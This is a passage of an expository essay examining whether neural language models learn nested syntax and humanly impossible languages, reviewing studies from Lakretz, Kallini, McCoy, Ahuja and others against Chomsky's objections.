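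The clearest link between how a network works internally and how it handles nesting comes from the older LSTMs. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues found that an LSTM stored the grammatical number of a distant subject in a very small group of units, which suggested that it couldn't keep track of two distant subjects at once. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", those units would still be storing the number of "keys" when the network also had to store the number of "man". Simulations confirmed the prediction. The network got the outer verb right but did worse than chance on the inner one. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) concludes that the LSTM had learned agreement for at most one degree of nesting and was not processing the sentences recursively.

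GPT-2 failed on the same inner verb, but when Lakretz and colleagues reported this, nobody had identified a matching mechanism in transformers. An intervention could test whether a transformer has a recursive mechanism. Researchers would train it on sentences with up to three levels of embedding and give it one with four. They would then change its internal representation of whether the innermost subject is singular or plural, and see whether only that subject's verb changed. They could also check whether the same components carry a subject's number at the first and fourth levels. If each level had its own components, the network would be closer to a finite-state machine with separate states for every depth, and it would have none for the fourth.

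## The reverse objection: that neural learners are too flexible

In 1956, Chomsky argued that finite-state Markov models were too weak to generate English. He made nearly the opposite complaint about chatbots in "The False Promise of ChatGPT", a 2023 New York Times essay written with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, which objected that these programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". A humanly impossible language is one that no child could acquire in the normal way, such as one that makes a sentence negative by putting a certain word in fourth position, whatever phrases the sentence contains. If a network could learn such a language as readily as English, its success with English would not explain why human languages build sentences out of nested phrases.

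The argument has three premises:

1. There are languages that people cannot learn in the normal way, because people have an inborn bias towards rules based on phrase structure.
2. Neural language models learn these languages as easily as human ones.
3. A learner that finds both kinds of language equally easy cannot explain why human languages have the structure they do.

If all three claims are true, neural language models can't explain why human language is recursive. None of the claims depends on the proof that English is not a finite-state language. Reversing a grammar's rules doesn't change how recursive it is, so the proof applies equally to English and backwards English and can't explain why children learn only one of them. The proof would still hold even if networks turned out to be very bad at learning backwards English.

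Both complaints can also be true of the same model. A small finite-state grammar is too weak for English because it can't handle unlimited nesting. It is also too flexible to explain English, because it can require the fourth word of every sentence to be "not".

### What people can't learn

Linguists have no agreed test of whether a language is impossible. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, explain why the evidence is limited. Migration and contact have influenced which languages exist, adults in experiments already speak a language, and exposing a child only to an impossible language would be unethical. A language may also be absent for reasons unrelated to learning. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, give the example of an English in which speakers say every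 sentence four times.

A 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues casts some doubt on the first premise. They taught volunteers real Italian and an altered version with impossible rules. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the volunteers learned the altered version about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that the brain uses different regions to process the two kinds of language.

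People evidently can learn some impossible rules, so the premise has to be about how they learn. The volunteers may plausibly have solved the rules as they would a puzzle, but this explanation makes networks harder to test, because a good score on an impossible language doesn't show whether the network learned it the way it learns English.

### English and scrambled English

Chomsky and others who claimed that networks learn both kinds of language equally well had cited a single experiment, in which Mitchell and Bowers (2020) found that recurrent networks learned subject–verb agreement even in unnatural languages, including one with reversed sentences. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim more widely. They trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on BabyLM, a collection of English meant to resemble what a child hears, and on altered versions of it,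 using five networks for each version. They then measured the networks' perplexity on new sentences. A perplexity of 20 means that a network is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

The networks did best on English. They did worst when the words in each sentence were in random order, and next worst when all sentences of the same length were shuffled in the same arbitrary way. Shuffling words within short stretches did less harm. The differences were small for reversed sentences and for rules based on counting words.

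Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the large differences prove nothing, because a random shuffle leaves no word order to learn and a separate shuffle for every sentence length amounts to many languages instead of one. They add that a learner that is good at one kind of data must be bad at another, so some failures were certain in advance. They rely instead on the finding that GPT-2 learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered version was harder than English.

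The mathematics of prediction partly supports Bowers and Mitchell. Any rearrangement that can be undone, such as reversal, leaves the probabilities of whole sentences unchanged, so an ideal predictor would reach the same perplexity on the altered language as on English. A random shuffle can't be undone, and even an ideal predictor would have to guess among the 3,628,800 possible orders of a sentence of ten different words. Poor results on random shuffles are therefore not evidence of a bias towards human language. Poor results on a fixed shuffle do reveal something about the learner, because a fixed shuffle can be undone and an ideal predictor would do as well on it as on English.

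To look more closely at the counting rules, Kallini and colleagues replaced verb endings with a marker for singular or plural, placed either directly after the verb or four words later. GPT-2 learned both rules, though it predicted the marker better when it came directly after the verb. By changing the networks' internal values, they found that networks trained on either rule carried the subject's number to the marker in much the same way. This gives some support to Chomsky's side, if people really do use different brain regions for the two kinds of rule.

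The linguist Tim Hunter has objected that these experiments don't compare impossible languages with ones based on phrases. The rule used for comparison, which puts a marker directly after the verb, doesn't depend on phrases either. GPT-2 may learn connections between neighbouring words more easily. Kallini and colleagues explain their results in roughly the same way, by "information locality", the tendency for the words that best predict each other to be close together.

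McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, isolated this tendency with artificial languages of six symbols. They interleaved sequences from several independent sources, so that the symbols just before a given position did not help predict the symbol there. In the comparison languages, the same sequences came one after another. GPT-2 got within 1 per cent of the best possible loss on every language, but it learned the interleaved ones more slowly, and adding sources generally slowed it further. A transformer trained to fill in missing symbols instead of predicting the next one showed no such delay.

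A preference for nearby information could help explain why human languages tend to keep related words together. But it is a poor explanation of centre-embedding, which puts whole clauses between a noun and its verb.

### Other languages and larger models

Two studies from 2025 repeated the comparison in other languages and reached different conclusions. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences into 12 languages. The English version had about 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. With that much English text, they got the same difficulty ranking as Kallini and colleagues. In 11 of the 12 languages, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all its altered versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping the words in each pair made almost no difference.

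Ziv and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. In most comparisons, the two learning curves almost coincided. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder, but complete reversal and exchanging the first and third words of each sentence each made only two harder.

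This count gives every comparison equal weight, however small the difference. Exchanging two words also leaves most of a long sentence intact, and complete reversal preserves its nested phrases. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their different way of splitting text into tokens and other training choices could have affected the results. They argue that a sound measure of learning shouldn't depend so much on such choices. That is reasonable, but it also means their own result can't establish that GPT-2 has no bias towards human languages.

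Both studies found another problem with perplexity. Yang and colleagues' networks had higher perplexity on Russian, Turkish and Arabic than on English with its words shuffled in groups of three. In the study by Ziv and colleagues, Russian and Italian had higher perplexity than every altered version of the other seven languages. Since children learn Russian and Italian without difficulty, high perplexity can't be a sign that a language is impossible for people to learn.

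In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) compared how well GPT-2 and LSTMs learned normal and altered English. GPT-2 did worse on reversed English than on normal English, with up to 2.25 times the loss. On BabyLM, it did almost as well as on normal English when the placement of negation depended on whether the number of words was odd or even. LSTMs showed little difference between the languages. These results are weak evidence because Wang and Ma trained only one network for each condition, and other studies found much smaller effects of reversal.

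All these experiments used small networks. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher, in per cent, the perplexity was on each altered version of English than on a matching unaltered version.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
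| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Every second word first, then the rest | 30.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Reversal from a random point | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Complete reversal | 1.1 | −0.5 | not reported | not reported |

The larger Qwen model had smaller gaps for every reversible change, but a larger gap for the random shuffle. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely less on grammar and more on meaning. A simpler explanation is that larger models are closer to ideal predictors, and only the random shuffle would affect an ideal predictor.

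These results support the second premise for counting rules and reversal, but less strongly for fixed shuffles. However, the Llama and Qwen models had trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they saw the altered English. A person who already reads English can also learn to read it backwards. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a large network would learn if it started with an impossible language.

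### Choosing between word order and structure

A learner that can learn both kinds of rule may still be biased toward one when the data fit both. The usual test again uses questions like "Can eagles that are alive fly?" For "My walrus that will eat can giggle", the structural rule moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front, giving "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", while the word-order rule moves the first auxiliary, giving "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?"

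In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained 1,200 recurrent networks on this task, using six network designs, two artificial fragments of English and 100 random starting points for each combination. The training questions fitted both rules. The networks were also trained to copy statements like the one about the hungry walrus, but not to turn them into questions. In the test they seldom produced the whole question correctly, so McCoy and colleagues scored only its first word.

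Only one design, a gated recurrent network with attention, strongly preferred the structural rule. Without attention, the same kind of network followed the word-order rule almost every time, as did most of the LSTMs. Futrell and Mahowald's summary that recurrent networks learned the word-order rule is true of several designs but not all. All six designs chose the correct auxiliary more often when the auxiliaries had to agree with their subjects, because agreement provides further evidence of structure.

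In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found that whether networks learned the structural rule depended on the training objective. McCoy and colleagues had trained their networks only to produce the output sentence. Ahuja and colleagues also trained transformers to predict every word of both the statement and the question, as a language model does. They compared five objectives on tasks that included English and German questions, passives and verb agreement. Only language modelling consistently led to the structural rule. On English questions, transformers trained this way produced the correct first word about 75 per cent of the time on average, and some always did. A recurrent network also changed from the word-order rule to the structural one when they switched its objective to language modelling.

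Predicting the whole text may favour structure because phrases help predict many words, whereas moving an auxiliary affects only a few. Ahuja and colleagues tested this idea by scoring grammars for simplicity and fit, as Perfors and colleagues had done. With 120 sentence types, a context-free grammar scored better than a finite-state one, and a transformer trained on such sentences followed the structural rule. With only 12 types, the best-scoring grammar allowed any category to follow any other, and the transformer showed no preference. The preference for structure therefore also depends on how varied the training sentences are.

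A network kept the word-order rule after it began to follow the structural one. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained network that chose the right auxiliary 30 per cent of the time. Switching off one set of its attention components left a smaller network that was always right, and switching off a different set left one that always followed the word-order rule. Both were still present at the end of training. When the training data included questions that fitted only one of the two rules, the researchers could no longer find a smaller network that followed the other.

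A transformer can thus generalise by structure when the data are ambiguous and by word order when the data support that instead. On Chomsky's account, a child never considers the word-order rule.

The results are worse when networks learn from the language that children hear. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) reports that LSTMs and transformers trained on transcripts of speech to children predicted the text well, but treated questions in a way that was closer to the word-order rule. Ahuja and colleagues' success may therefore depend on their artificial data, which had 50,000 sentence pairs designed to teach the task.

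### What would explain human language?

In 2023, Piantadosi concluded from the success of language models that they "refute Chomsky's approach to language". Hao describes the underlying argument as an existence proof. If a network without built-in grammatical rules learns something that supposedly requires them, then learning it doesn't require them. This is a good argument against any claim that learning without such rules is impossible, but it doesn't show that children learn the same way.

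Kodner and colleagues replied that a scientific theory must explain its subject, which large language models mostly fail to do. Roni Katzir, a linguist, has developed this criticism with several colleagues. As Ziv and colleagues present it, a network serves as a proxy for an unwritten theory of language. If a network without linguistic biases matched people, the case for such biases in people would be weaker. Katzir and his colleagues argue that the match is poor, because models don't properly separate what is correct from what is likely and don't learn certain restrictions on questions as people do. On this view, the experiments with impossible languages don't change the case for inborn biases.

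Bowers and Mitchell go further, arguing that a network's success with even some impossible languages falsifies it as a model of human learning. That standard seems too strict, because Musso's volunteers also succeeded with an impossible language. Bowers and Mitchell's objection about data, which Bolhuis and colleagues share, is harder to answer. Children learn quickly, as one would expect if they start with strong biases, while language models need many orders of magnitude more text.

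Futrell and Mahowald accept that people may have inborn biases, including some specific to language, but deny that these must exclude impossible languages altogether. In a neural network, many weak preferences can favour some languages without ruling out the rest, much as a prior probability does. Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz object that this contrast between soft and hard constraints makes little sense, since every learner has a fixed set of hypotheses it can consider. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this is true but trivial, because a network's preferences within that set matter much more than the set's limits.

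Rawski and Heinz are right that no learner is unlimited, and Chomsky and his co-authors were wrong to describe ChatGPT and similar programs as "unlimited in what they can 'learn'". Transformers, for example, fail to learn how to tell whether a string has an even number of 1s. But limits like this don't explain why human languages have nested phrases.

The third premise is also doubtful, because learning is only one of the things that affect which languages survive. Ziv and colleagues note that small differences in how easy things are to learn could add up over many generations. Suppose two ways of forming questions compete, and the odds in favour of the easier one rise by 1 per cent each generation. After 500 generations, those odds would be about 145 times as high. So a learner that can learn both, but finds one slightly easier, could help explain why nearly all languages use that one.

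A strict inborn limit predicts that no community will ever adopt a counting rule as part of its ordinary grammar, while a weak bias predicts only that such rules will be rare. The absence of counting rules from known languages fits the strict limit better, but a weak bias acting over hundreds of generations could produce nearly the same result.

Kallini and Potts propose investigating these biases by changing a network's design, data or objective and seeing which changes make it learn human languages more easily than impossible ones. For instance, researchers could weaken the network's memory for earlier words, since human memory is weaker than a network's. Ahuja and colleagues have already shown in an experiment that changing the objective can produce a preference for structure. But to explain human language, researchers would also need evidence that children have a similar bias.

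Existing impossible languages are not well suited to testing recursion, because they mostly change word order or use counting rules. A better test would compare two agreement rules over equal distances, one based on nested clauses and the other on the number of words. If networks learned the nested rule more easily, a preference for nearby words could not be the reason.
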